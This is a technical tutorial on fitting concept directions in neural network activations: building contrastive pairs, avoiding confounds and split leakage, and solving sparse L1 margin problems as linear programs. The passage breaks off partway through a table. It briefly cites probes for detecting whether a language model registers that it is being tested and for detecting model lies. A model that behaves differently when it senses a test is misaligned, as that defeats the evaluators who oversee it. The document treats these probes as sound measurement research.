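# Fitting sparse concept directions from contrastive activation pairs, and how they compare with logistic probes

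## Concept directions and what they are used for

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. The list a layer computes for an input is the input's activation at that layer. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examines AlphaZero, a self-taught chess program whose twenty main layers each hold 256 values for every square of the board, or 16,384 numbers per position. A language model computes a separate activation at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word).

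A person can learn almost nothing from reading an activation as a list of numbers. A concept direction is one way to extract information from it. It is a vector with as many coordinates as the activation, chosen so that the activations of inputs with some concept (stripes in a photograph, a bishop pair on a chessboard, positive sentiment in a film review) lie further along it than those of inputs without the concept. Fitting the vector requires labelled examples but no retraining of the network, and is much easier than working out what the vector represents.

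### Scores, angles and lengths

An activation's score along a direction is the dot product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For the direction $v = (3, 4)$ and the activation $a = (2, 1)$, the score is $3 \times 2 + 4 \times 1 = 10$. Doubling $v$ doubles every score but doesn't change the ranking of the inputs, so only the orientation of a concept direction matters.

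Cosine similarity compares only the orientations of two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, here $10 / (5 \times 2.24) \approx 0.89$. A value of 1 means the same orientation, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite orientation. In a space with many coordinates, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle. With $d$ coordinates, their cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or 1/128 in an AlphaZero layer. A modest-looking cosine can therefore reflect a good deal of overlap. In an image classifier, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured a cosine of 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to be in the same room.

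"Length" so far has meant the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared coordinates. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. The vectors $(3, 4)$ and $(5, 0)$ both have an L2 norm of 5, but their L1 norms are 7 and 5. A penalty on the L2 norm is therefore the same for both vectors, while a penalty on the L1 norm is smaller for $(5, 0)$, which has all its weight on one coordinate. This is why fitting with an L1 penalty favours sparse directions.

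### The assumption that a concept lies along a line

Using a direction at all presupposes something about the network, namely that an activation has roughly the form

$$a(x) = c(x)\,p + r(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the amount of the concept in input $x$, $p$ is a vector that stays the same for all inputs, and $r(x)$ is everything else the layer encodes. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong form, on which networks encode every feature they use as a direction, from a weak form, on which they encode some features so. Counterexamples have sunk the strong form. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance, and no single line captures a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, since its defender can always reply that the failed feature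 was not one of the "some".

How well a linear classifier performs also depends on how the experimenter describes the concept. Lee and colleagues describe work on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white ones in its activations with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the stones on the same boards were relabelled as "my stone" and "your stone", accuracy was 99% at the fourth layer. They conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. This seems right, and it applies to every fitted direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as "not one hypothesis but a family".

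A concept direction need not line up with a single neuron. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), a layer that stores features linearly, in a form later layers can read linearly, has room for exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons. A layer holding that many would have to spread most of them over several neurons.

### Detecting, explaining and changing behaviour

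People fit concept directions for three purposes, and a direction that serves one of them may fail at another.

Detection is the least demanding use of a concept direction. A detector computes the score of a new input and compares it with a threshold, or ranks a set of inputs by score. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) ranked pictures of stripes by their cosine similarity to a direction for "CEO", and the top three showed pinstripes. A detector can use anything that accompanies the concept. If CEOs in the photographs wear pinstripes, then pinstripes help detect them for as long as the association lasts.

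Explaining what the network encodes is more exacting, because here the orientation itself is the finding. Kim and colleagues wanted to know how far the classification "zebra" depends on stripes. Writing $h(a)$ for the network's zebra score as a function of the activation, they computed the directional derivative

$$S = \nabla h(a) \cdot v,$$

the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activation moves a small step along the stripes direction $v$. Their summary figure is the share of zebra images for which $S$ is positive. If $v$ tilts towards grassland, $S$ mixes sensitivity to stripes with sensitivity to grassland, and nothing in the number gives the mixture away. Detection also leaves a further question open. A concept may be decodable from an activation although the later layers make no use of it, and Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often runs the two claims together.

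Steering changes a model's behaviour by editing the activation $a$ while the network runs. Adding the concept means replacing $a$ with $a + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Removing it means subtracting the activation's component along $v$, which gives $a - (v \cdot a)\,v$ when $v$ has length 1. Steering depends on how the later layers respond, and a direction that steers well does not necessarily detect the concept well. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, compared directions from probes with directions from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the network's weights. On the language model Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA produced the wanted behaviour with an average accuracy of 78.8% over ten tasks, against 64.0% for adding a fixed multiple of a probe's direction. As detectors, the LoRA directions averaged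 70.6% across layers, only slightly above the 66.4% of random directions, while the probe's directions reached 96.1%.

LoRA has an advantage in that comparison because it adjusts the strength of its edit to the input. When Hsu and colleagues let steering do the same, random directions reached 72.4% on that model and the probe's directions reached 86.5%. Successful steering is therefore fairly weak evidence that a direction represents the concept, unless random directions have been tested the same way.

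### The difference in means

The simplest concept direction needs no optimiser. Average the activations of the $n_+$ inputs with the concept, average those of the $n_-$ inputs without it, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} a_i^{+} \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} a_j^{-}.$$

When the two groups are the same size, $v$ is also the average of the difference vectors (positive minus negative), however the positives and negatives are paired. Careful matching of the two groups still matters, because any average difference between them ends up in $v$, whether or not it belongs to the concept.

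A classifier trained on the same activations will usually find a different direction from the difference in means. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the first of two coordinates, while an unrelated factor, such as brightness, raises or lowers both together. If average brightness is equal in the two groups, the difference in means is $(1, 0)$, which is exactly the change the concept makes. Scores along this direction are noisy because brightness also moves the first coordinate. The direction $(1, -1)$ cancels out brightness and separates the groups perfectly, so a classifier learns that direction instead. It is 45 degrees from the concept direction, and steering with it would also lower the second coordinate, which the concept does not affect.

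In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in real networks. They inserted artificial concepts into images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and used pairs of images with and without the insertion to establish a true direction. The difference in means was closer to this direction than a linear classifier's weights were in all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16, and on three datasets, but the classifier was better at separating images with the concept from those without it. The true direction is closely related to the method it favours, since averaging the changes between paired images amounts to a difference in means. Still, the change that the concept itself makes is a sensible target for explanation and steering.

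### Why training accuracy means little

Three points in a plane that don't all lie on one line can be labeled positive or negative in eight ways, and for each of them a straight line can separate the positives from the negatives. No line can do this for the four corners of a square if one pair of opposite corners is positive and the other is negative. With more coordinates, larger sets of points can be separated however they are labeled, and a typical activation has far more coordinates than there are examples.

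Suppose there are 100 examples with 16,384 coordinates each. A direction $v$ separates them if its score is +1 on every positive example and −1 on every negative one. These conditions are 100 linear equations in 16,384 unknowns, and they have a solution for every possible labelling, including a random one, as long as none of the 100 activations is a weighted sum of the others. The solution is not unique, because adding to $v$ any vector orthogonal to all 100 activations leaves the training scores unchanged, and such vectors form a space of 16,284 dimensions. Two directions can therefore both separate the training data perfectly and be nearly orthogonal to each other. Which direction a fit returns depends on the loss, the penalty and sometimes the solver.

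Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained classifiers for 148 concepts, such as "building" and "dog", using 50 positive and 50 negative images for each. Every classifier separated its training images without error, but accuracy on new images averaged 81%. Kim and colleagues had already noted that a randomly chosen set of images also yields a vector. To guard against this, they refit the direction, typically 500 times, against fresh batches of random images, and kept a concept only if its effect on the network's output stayed consistent.

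Testing on unseen inputs can show that a direction has only memorised its examples, but a direction can pass this test and still point far from the true one. Suppose every coordinate varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the concept raises 100 of the 16,384 coordinates by 1 each, and the direction is the difference in means between 50 positives and 50 negatives. The true shift has length $\sqrt{100} = 10$. Each coordinate of the estimate has an error of about $\sqrt{1/50 + 1/50} = 0.2$, and over all the coordinates these errors form a vector of length about $0.2 \times 128 = 25.6$. The fitted direction then has a cosine of only about 0.36 with the true one. It would still put about 97% of new inputs on the correct side of a threshold, because the two groups' mean scores would be 3.6 standard deviations apart. Real coordinates vary together, so these figures are only illustrative.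 Nearly all of the error here is in coordinates the concept doesn't affect, which is why one might want a fit that sets most coordinates to zero. Confounded examples are a separate problem. In tests by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, classifiers that were never shown the concept scored not far below ordinary ones.

### From linear probes to sparse vectors

Training small classifiers on a network's activations goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a linear classifier, which they called a probe, to each layer of an image network and trained it to predict the network's own output classes. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer measured. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many features would overfit, so they reduced the number by taking a random subset or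 by pooling over the image.

Kim and colleagues replaced the output classes with any concept a user could illustrate, sometimes using as few as 30 pictures from a search engine. They were interested in the classifier's weights rather than its accuracy. They called the vector perpendicular to the boundary between examples and counterexamples a "concept activation vector", a term still used for concept directions in image networks. Later work on chess networks added sparsity. McGrath and colleagues used L1-penalised probes, and two years later Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for the vector of smallest L1 norm that ranks positive positions above negative ones.

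Each of these methods involves choosing whether to pair examples, which loss to use, and which penalty to add. A paired fit requires only that each positive score higher than its partner, while a pooled fit uses one threshold to separate all positives from all negatives. The loss determines how much a wrong result, or a correct one with a small margin, counts against a vector. The penalty determines which vector is chosen among the many that fit the examples about equally well.

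| Fit | Pairing | Loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | makes no difference | squared error, predicting activations from labels | none |
| Concept activation vector, usual form (Kim and colleagues) | pooled | hinge | L2 |
| Logistic probe (Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues) | pooled | logistic | none |
| Sparse probe (McGrath and colleagues) | pooled | squared error | L1 |
| Sparse constraint-based vector (Schut and colleagues) | paired | none; the orderings are strict constraints | L1 |

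The usual concept activation vector and the constraint-based vector differ in every column, so if one did better on some network, it would be unclear whether the pairing, the loss or the penalty was responsible.

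## Building the pairs and preparing the activations

Pairing comes first of these three choices in practice, because the loss and the penalty can use only the comparisons in the data.

### Three ways to pair

A matched pair consists of an input and an edited copy in which only the concept differs. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) inserts 100 subjects per concept into a template, which gives pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Random pairing combines positives with negatives from a separate collection, regardless of content. One can also compare every positive with every negative.

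With 100 positives and 100 negatives, one-to-one pairing gives 100 constraints, while comparing every positive with every negative gives 10,000. The larger set holds less information than 10,000 independent constraints would, because each activation appears in 100 pairs and the difference vectors all lie in a space of at most 199 dimensions. As strict orderings, the 10,000 constraints are equivalent to a pooled fit, because if every positive scores at least as high as every negative, a single threshold fits between the lowest positive score and the highest negative score. Schut and colleagues used constraints of this kind for labelled chess concepts, so their vector for those concepts is in effect a pooled fit. For sequences of moves, they paired positions by depth.

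The equivalence ends once a fit tolerates errors. A negative that outscores all 100 positives counts as 100 violations when every positive is paired with every negative, but as one under one-to-one pairing. If the fit sums the loss over pairs, going from 100 pairs to 10,000 also makes the total loss about a hundred times larger relative to the penalty, so the penalty strength needs retuning.

With one-to-one matched pairs, a direction only has to score each positive example above its own match. "A chef is happy" must score higher than "a chef is sad" but not necessarily higher than "a coach is sad", so the direction isn't penalized for scoring chefs and coaches differently. With random pairs, it is penalized for such differences, which average out only over many pairs.

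Matched inputs are not always available. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) uses the difference in means for unpaired data and compares within a single input when the dataset supplies matched alternatives. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead creates pairs after the fact, joining each positive activation to the nearest negative one in the same batch by cosine similarity. Several positives can share a negative under this rule, so the average of the difference vectors no longer equals the difference in means. The rule is also biased towards small differences. A mislabelled negative that contains the concept probably lies close to many positives, and would then enter many pairs.

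### What subtraction removes and what it leaves

In the notation used earlier, an activation is $c(x)\,p + r(x)$, where $r(x)$ is everything the layer encodes besides the concept. The difference vector of a pair is then

$$a^{+} - a^{-} = (c^{+} - c^{-})\,p + (r^{+} - r^{-}).$$

In the last bracket, everything the two members share cancels, leaving any differences besides the concept. Averaging over more pairs shrinks differences that vary at random from pair to pair, but not a difference that recurs in every pair, such as a longer positive text. More data of the same kind only makes the estimate of that recurring difference more precise.

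The two activations in a pair can have a large part in common. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that stop just before the wanted behaviour. One prompt had an instruction and some sample answers about dogs, followed by a new question and the unfinished answer "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". They then gave the model only the new question and unfinished answer. The cosine similarity between the two activations was 0.77 in the language model Gemma-2-9B, 0.82 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.55 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma and Qwen, most of the layer's activation at that point was unrelated to dogs.

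Removing the contribution of the identical ending greatly improved steering. Ye and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it showed the target behaviour and was still readable. The mean activation of the positive prompts alone succeeded in 29% of cases on Gemma, 17% on Llama and 41% on Qwen. Subtracting the activations of negative prompts with the same layout but different questions raised these figures to 60%, 35% and 58%. Subtracting the activations of the identical ending, which they call tail subtraction, raised them to 86%, 55% and 73%. However, the tail-only prompt is much shorter than its partner, so the difference vector also includes any effect of having earlier conversation in the prompt. This did little harm to steering here, but a detector fitted to the same pairs might respond to conversation length.

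### Unwanted differences in text

Pairs that look reasonable often differ in more than the intended concept. To illustrate formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" with "Text a friend about how the quarter went". These prompts differ in medium and addressee as well as tone, so a direction for "email rather than text message" would fit the pair as well as one for formality.

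Multiple-choice pairs avoid differences in wording, but their answer letters differ. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two prompts contain the same question about quantum computing and the same two candidate answers, one expert and one plain. The prompts differ only in the last character, which is "A" for the expert answer and "B" for the plain one. If the expert answer is A in every pair, the difference vector at that character captures the difference between the letters as well as the difference in expertise. The letter difference averages out if the expert answer is A in half the pairs and B in the other half.

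A probe can also separate two groups of text by their format alone. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a language model registers that it is being tested. Probes trained to distinguish benchmark questions from casual requests reach nearly 100% accuracy through format alone, even when the two groups are matched for length. The paper's remedy is to include test and everyday inputs in both formats, so that format no longer predicts the label. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports a similar case with captions from two sources, where a probe's AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.730 once both groups had the same presentation. (The AUC is the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, so 0.5 is guessing.) The paper treats any near-perfect AUC as a warning sign, which is sensible for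 concepts that people find hard to judge.

The most detailed account of how to build clean pairs comes from Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*. Their aim was to steer a model from one word to a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank". Each pair consists of two lists of clues, as in a guessing game. Both lists might contain "money" and "finance", while only one has "teller" and only the other has "bonds". The shared clues keep both members in the same domain. A language model wrote 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, and four filters cut them to about 130:

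- a set of fixed rules, which rejects lists that contain either word or a near-synonym, use empty clues such as "thing", or differ in length by more than two tokens;
- a check by a second call to the language model, for instance that the clues fit and the lists match in style;
- a logistic probe, which must separate the positive lists from the negative ones in the steered model's activations with an AUC of at least 0.70;
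- the removal of near-duplicates.

Wang and colleagues then left out one filter at a time. On a scale from 0 to 2, steering scored 1.28 with all four filters, 1.26 without the removal of duplicates, 1.18 without the fixed rules, 1.11 without the language model's check and 0.84 without the probe. The probe filter mattered most, but it keeps pairs because a linear direction separates them, so the surviving pairs can't be used to test fairly how well a linear direction separates the concept. Wang and colleagues tested steering on other prompts, which avoids this problem.

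They also used the clue lists to steer behaviour. For refusing harmful requests, their vector scored 1.66 and a vector from multiple-choice pairs scored 1.36. On harmless requests, where refusal is a fault, the scores were 0.28 and 0.58, compared with 0.08 without steering. Their vector averages three contrasts with different source words, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pairs' format. They call the behavioural results preliminary.

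Some bad pairs can only be detected in the activations. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) computes the cosines between directions from different prompt pairs for one concept. If the pairs form groups with high cosines within each group and low or negative cosines between groups, the groups represent different things. Dropping the smaller group improved steering for some concepts but worsened it for one concept on Gemma 3 27B, apparently because the dropped pairs added useful variety. Braun (2025) found in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that, across 36 datasets, steering was more reliable when the difference vectors were more closely aligned. Alignment doesn't prove that the pairs are clean, since a recurring length difference within the pairs would also align the vectors.

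Using one template for all pairs removes wording differences but can make the direction specific to that template. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), directions separating true from false statements had low cosine similarity with directions for the same task when the prompt also asked whether the statement was correct. Directions from differently worded instructions were close to one another, so the presence of an instruction mattered more than its wording. It seems wise to use several templates, with both members of each pair in the same one.

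### Layer and token position

In a language model, a fit normally uses activations from one layer, taken at one token or averaged over tokens. Ye and colleagues compared these choices for steering on 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding happy or refusing to answer, and kept the later steps fixed. The figures are success rates averaged over the three models.

| Text given to the model | Last token | Average over tokens |
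|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer, gave the most effective directions. The answers alone gave the least effective ones, even though they visibly contain the target behaviour. Each figure is the best over a grid of layers and strengths, which inflates all of them. When Ye and colleagues chose the layer and strength on separate questions, the last token of the prompt still beat the average over answers by 20 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model.

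For detection, a later position may be better. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a probe improved markedly when it used the end-of-turn marker instead of the statement's last token. Any position has to come after the point where the two members of a pair first differ. These models process text from left to right, so the members have identical activations up to that point, and their difference vector there is zero.

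This can happen by accident. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) fitted probes to predict which of two replies people preferred, using pairs of conversations that were the same except for the final reply. An earlier version kept only the first 384 tokens, which removed every difference between the members in 615 of 8,000 test pairs. Another 34 pairs were identical from the start. Kirin had counted all these ties as errors, and counting them as one half instead raised accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6%. Averaging over tokens causes a subtler problem when one reply is longer, because the shared conversation then makes up a smaller part of that member's average and subtraction no longer removes it completely.

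There is no simple rule for choosing the layer. Wang and colleagues tested steering on a tenth of their prompts and chose layer 11 of Llama and layer 8 of Qwen, about a third of the way through each model. Accuracy on held-out training data can be a misleading guide. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes to detect a conflict between a text and a model's own memory, then applied them to claims drawn from biographies with an altered year. Held-out accuracy was higher at layer 20 (88%) than at layer 28 (82%), but on the new claims the AUC was only 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28. Random directions at layer 28 had AUCs from 0.09 to 0.91, so detection results need to be compared with random directions, just as steering results do.

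### Putting the coordinates on one scale

An L1 penalty grows with the size of the weights, and a coordinate with large values needs only a small weight to change the score. Suppose the concept raises one coordinate by 5 and another by 2, and their standard deviations are 10 and 1. Raising the score by 1 takes a weight of 0.2 on the first coordinate or 0.5 on the second. The penalty is therefore smaller when the first coordinate is used, even though the groups are only half a standard deviation apart on it and two standard deviations apart on the second.

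Standardising changes the outcome. It replaces each coordinate $a_j$ with $(a_j - \mu_j)/s_j$, where $\mu_j$ is its mean and $s_j$ its standard deviation. The concept now raises the two coordinates by 0.5 and 2, the required weights are 2 and 0.5, and the penalty favours the second coordinate. A fit on standardised activations returns weights $w_j$ for the standardised coordinates. Since

$$\sum_j w_j\,\frac{a_j - \mu_j}{s_j} = \sum_j \frac{w_j}{s_j}\,a_j - \text{constant},$$

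the direction for the original activations has coordinates $v_j = w_j/s_j$. Forgetting this step changes the orientation. With weights of 0.5 on both coordinates of the example, the correct direction is $(0.05, 0.5)$, which is 39 degrees away from $(0.5, 0.5)$. A difference in means needs the opposite conversion, because it is a displacement and not a set of weights: one multiplies each coordinate by $s_j$.

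Standard scaling software also subtracts the mean, which is a problem for paired fits when it is applied to the difference vectors, because it removes the average difference that the fit should find. Difference vectors should only be divided by $s_j$. Subtracting the mean from single activations is harmless, since it cancels within each pair. If a coordinate hardly varies, dividing by its tiny $s_j$ magnifies noise, so it is common to set a minimum for $s_j$.

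Activation scale also differs between layers. Yen measured an average activation length of 393 at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B and 273 at layer 28, where the model applies its final normalisation. If every coordinate shrank in that proportion, the weights would have to be 1.44 times as large to reach the same margin. A penalty strength tuned on one layer's raw activations is therefore too strong or too weak at the other.

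### Splitting without leaks

A test set should contain only examples that weren't used in the fit, which is easy to get wrong with pairs. Yen's training data had two versions of each example, one with a conflict and one without. Splitting the rows at random put many examples in both the training and test sets. Accuracy at layer 8 was then 24%, far below chance, because many test inputs closely resembled a training input with the opposite label. Splitting by example, which keeps both versions in the same set, gave 56%.

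Leakage between the training and test sets can also push accuracy up. A logistic regression on difference vectors needs examples of both classes, so people often add a negated copy of each vector with the opposite label. Kirin did this in the first version of the work and split by row, so the test set contained negated copies of training vectors. A probe that has fitted a vector automatically gets its negation right. Accuracy fell from 84.5% to 61.5% when the data were split by pair and the ends of the conversations were restored.

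Besides keeping the two members of each pair together, the split should keep together pairs that share a template, a person or a topic. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) builds 340 pairs from sentence templates that differ in one word, such as "man" and "woman", and keeps all sentences from the same context on one side of the split. How much this matters depends on the probe. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), which uses questions about scientists, holding out whole persons lowered the AUC of a small nonlinear probe on Llama from 0.904 to 0.765, but lowered the AUC of another method only from 0.917 to 0.908. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), grouping by the underlying problem changed the AUC by at most 0.003 on five models. The grouped split is the safer default because one can't tell in advance how much grouping will change the result.

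When a fit compares every positive with every negative, the activations have to be split into training and test sets before they are paired. With 100 positives and 100 negatives, randomly splitting the 10,000 pairs would put almost every activation in both sets. Setting aside 20 positives and 20 negatives first gives 6,400 training pairs and 400 test pairs, and leaves the 3,200 pairs that mix the two sets unused. The means and standard deviations for scaling should come from the training set alone, and choosing the layer and penalty strength requires a third set.

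### Common faults and how they show

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The members of each pair differ in length or format | Near-perfect accuracy, which a classifier given only length and format can match |
| The positive answer always has the same letter | Scores change sign when the letters are swapped |
| The pairs illustrate several concepts | Difference vectors form groups with low or negative cosines between them |
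| The text stops, or the chosen token comes, before the members differ | Some difference vectors are exactly zero |
| The software inserts the start-of-text marker twice, as happened to Yen with one model | The printed list of tokens begins with two identical markers |
| The weights still refer to standardised coordinates | Scores on raw activations rank inputs differently from the fitted model |
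| The scaling step has centred the difference vectors | Their average is zero |
| Pair members or negated copies sit on both sides of the split | Accuracy far above or below chance, which moves towards chance after a split by pair |
| Templates or persons recur on both sides of the split | Accuracy falls when whole templates or persons are held out |

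## Fitting a sparse direction with margin constraints

For $n$ pairs from the training set, let $d_i = a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}$ be the difference vector of pair $i$, with each coordinate divided by its standard deviation. The dot product $v \cdot d_i$ is the positive input's score minus its partner's, so the direction $v$ orders the pair correctly when it is above zero. When there are more coordinates than pairs, many directions order every training pair correctly, and the method in this section picks one with a small L1 norm.

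### The printed problem has only the zero solution

In their 2023 preprint on AlphaZero, Schut and colleagues state the problem as

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot a_i^{+} \ge v \cdot a_i^{-} \ \text{ for every pair } i,$$

where $\|v\|_1$ is the L1 norm. They solved it with CVXPY, a Python library for convex optimisation (problems in which every local minimum is also a global one).

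If every coordinate of $v$ is zero, both members of each pair score 0, which satisfies the constraint because $0 \ge 0$. The zero vector also has a smaller L1 norm than any other vector, so it is the only solution to the problem as stated, and it has no direction. Adding pairs can shrink the set of vectors that satisfy the constraints, but the zero vector always remains in it. Replacing $\ge$ with $>$ excludes the zero vector, but then no admissible vector has the smallest norm, because halving any admissible vector halves its norm and breaks no constraint.

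The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), has the same inequalities for sequences of moves in its main text, again without a margin or a fixed size for $v$. For labelled concepts, it gives a different example, $v \cdot a \ge 0$ for every position with the concept, and leaves the details to an appendix. The zero vector also satisfies this constraint. So does any vector that gives high scores to all positions, because the constraint doesn't involve positions without the concept.

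The vectors that Schut and colleagues fitted can't have been exactly zero. The preprint rates each vector by the share of held-out constraints it satisfies. The zero vector would satisfy all of them, but some of the reported shares are below 100%. Something missing from the printed equations therefore kept the vectors away from zero, and anyone reproducing the work has to supply a substitute.

A later adaptation has the same gap. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a chess-playing transformer and replaced the strict constraints with a loss to minimise over batches of $B$ pairs:

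$$L(v) = \lambda \|v\|_1 + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \max(0,\, -v \cdot d_i).$$

They describe this loss as maximising the margin, but its second term is already zero once a pair is in the right order, however small the margin. Halving $v$ halves both terms, so the loss always falls as $v$ shrinks, and its minimum is at $v = 0$. Their vectors weren't zero, since a zero vector couldn't produce the accuracies of up to 87% that they report. An optimiser that starts from a random vector and stops early returns a non-zero vector, but its orientation depends partly on the starting point and the number of steps.

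Many solvers stop when they are close enough to the minimum, so they may return coordinates of around $10^{-9}$ when the exact solution is the zero vector. Rescaling such a vector to length 1 turns numerical error into what looks like a concept direction.

### Requiring a margin

The usual remedy is to require each score difference to reach a fixed positive number:

$$\min_w \|w\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad w \cdot d_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every pair } i.$$

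The zero vector now violates every constraint. The margin of 1 is arbitrary, because requiring 5 instead would multiply the solution by 5 and leave its direction unchanged.

Two pairs in a space of two coordinates are enough to show how this works. Let their difference vectors be $d_1 = (2, 1)$ and $d_2 = (-1, 2)$. The constraints are

$$2w_1 + w_2 \ge 1, \qquad -w_1 + 2w_2 \ge 1.$$

Multiplying the first constraint by 0.6 and the second by 0.2 and adding them gives $w_1 + w_2 \ge 0.8$, so any vector that satisfies both constraints has an L1 norm of at least 0.8. The vector $(0.2, 0.6)$ has that norm and gives both pairs a score difference of 1, so it is the solution.

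Fixing the size of the vector also excludes zero. The version closest to the margin form limits $\|v\|_1$ to 1 and maximises the smallest score difference. In the example this gives $(0.25, 0.75)$, with a smallest score difference of 1.25. The orientation is the same as before, and this is true in general because dividing a solution of this version by its smallest score difference gives a solution of the margin form.

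Other ways of fixing the size of $v$ give different answers. Suppose we keep the printed constraints $v \cdot d_i \ge 0$ and require only that the average score difference be 1. The average of $d_1$ and $d_2$ is $(0.5, 1.5)$, so a unit of weight on the second coordinate raises the average score difference by 1.5, compared with only 0.5 for the first. The solution with the smallest L1 norm therefore puts all its weight on the second coordinate, giving $(0, 0.67)$, which is 18 degrees from $(0.2, 0.6)$. Fixing the L2 norm at 1 and minimising the L1 norm gives $(0, 1)$, which has the same direction as $(0, 0.67)$, but this problem isn't convex, and in a large space a solver may stop at a poor local minimum. A paper that reports sparse vectors needs to state how it excluded the zero vector, because the choice can affect which coordinates appear in the result.

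### The linear program

The margin problem looks awkward because absolute values have a kink at zero. A standard trick removes the kink. Write each coordinate as the difference of two non-negative numbers, $w_j = u_j - t_j$, and minimise the sum of all of them:

$$\min_{u,\,t} \sum_j (u_j + t_j) \quad \text{such that} \quad (u - t) \cdot d_i \ge 1, \quad u_j \ge 0, \quad t_j \ge 0.$$

A coordinate $w_j = -3$ could be written as $0 - 3$, which adds 3 to the objective, or as $2 - 5$, which adds 7. Whenever $u_j$ and $t_j$ are both positive, subtracting the smaller from both leaves $w_j$ unchanged and lowers the objective. At the minimum, at least one of them is therefore zero, so $u_j + t_j = |w_j|$.

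The objective and constraints are now all linear, so this is a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly and reliably. For an AlphaZero layer with 16,384 coordinates, the program has 32,768 variables and one constraint per pair.

Comparing every positive with every negative makes the program much larger. With 100 of each, the 10,000 difference vectors take up about 1.3 gigabytes in standard precision. The strict version can avoid this by requiring that, for some threshold $b$, all positives score at least $b + \tfrac12$ and all negatives at most $b - \tfrac12$. This pooled fit gives the same $w$ with 200 constraints and one extra variable. The shortcut doesn't work for fits that tolerate errors.

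### Slack and the hinge loss

The strict program has no solution if even one pair contradicts the rest. To allow for errors, give each pair a slack $\xi_i \ge 0$, the amount by which it may miss the margin, and charge for it at a rate $C$:

$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \|w\|_1 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i \quad \text{such that} \quad w \cdot d_i \ge 1 - \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

This is still a linear program. Since slack costs money, so to speak, no pair gets more of it than it needs at the minimum, which is $1 - w \cdot d_i$ if the pair falls short of the margin and zero if it doesn't. Substituting this amount removes the slack variables:

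$$\min_w\ \|w\|_1 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\ 1 - w \cdot d_i).$$

The terms in the sum are the hinge loss, so the constrained program and the penalised loss give the same fit. The only important difference in Lomasov and colleagues' loss is that it omits the 1 in the hinge terms. If the 1 is included and the terms are averaged instead of summed, their $\lambda$ corresponds to $1/(Cn)$.

A pair with a slack above 1 is in the wrong order, while a pair with a slack between 0 and 1 is in the right order but its score difference is too small. Because the hinge loss grows linearly, raising a pair's score difference by 0.1 reduces the loss by the same amount whether the pair is badly misordered or in the right order but at least 0.1 short of the margin. Pairs beyond the margin don't affect the solution. Adding a third pair with $d_3 = (5, 5)$ to the example leaves the solution at $(0.2, 0.6)$, where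 the new pair has a score difference of 4. The difference in means depends on every pair, so it moves from $(0.5, 1.5)$ to $(2, 2.67)$.

### What C does to the two pairs

With slack, the solution for $d_1 = (2, 1)$ and $d_2 = (-1, 2)$ depends on $C$.

| Value of $C$ | Solution | Score differences | Total slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | $(0, 0)$ | 0 and 0 | 2 |
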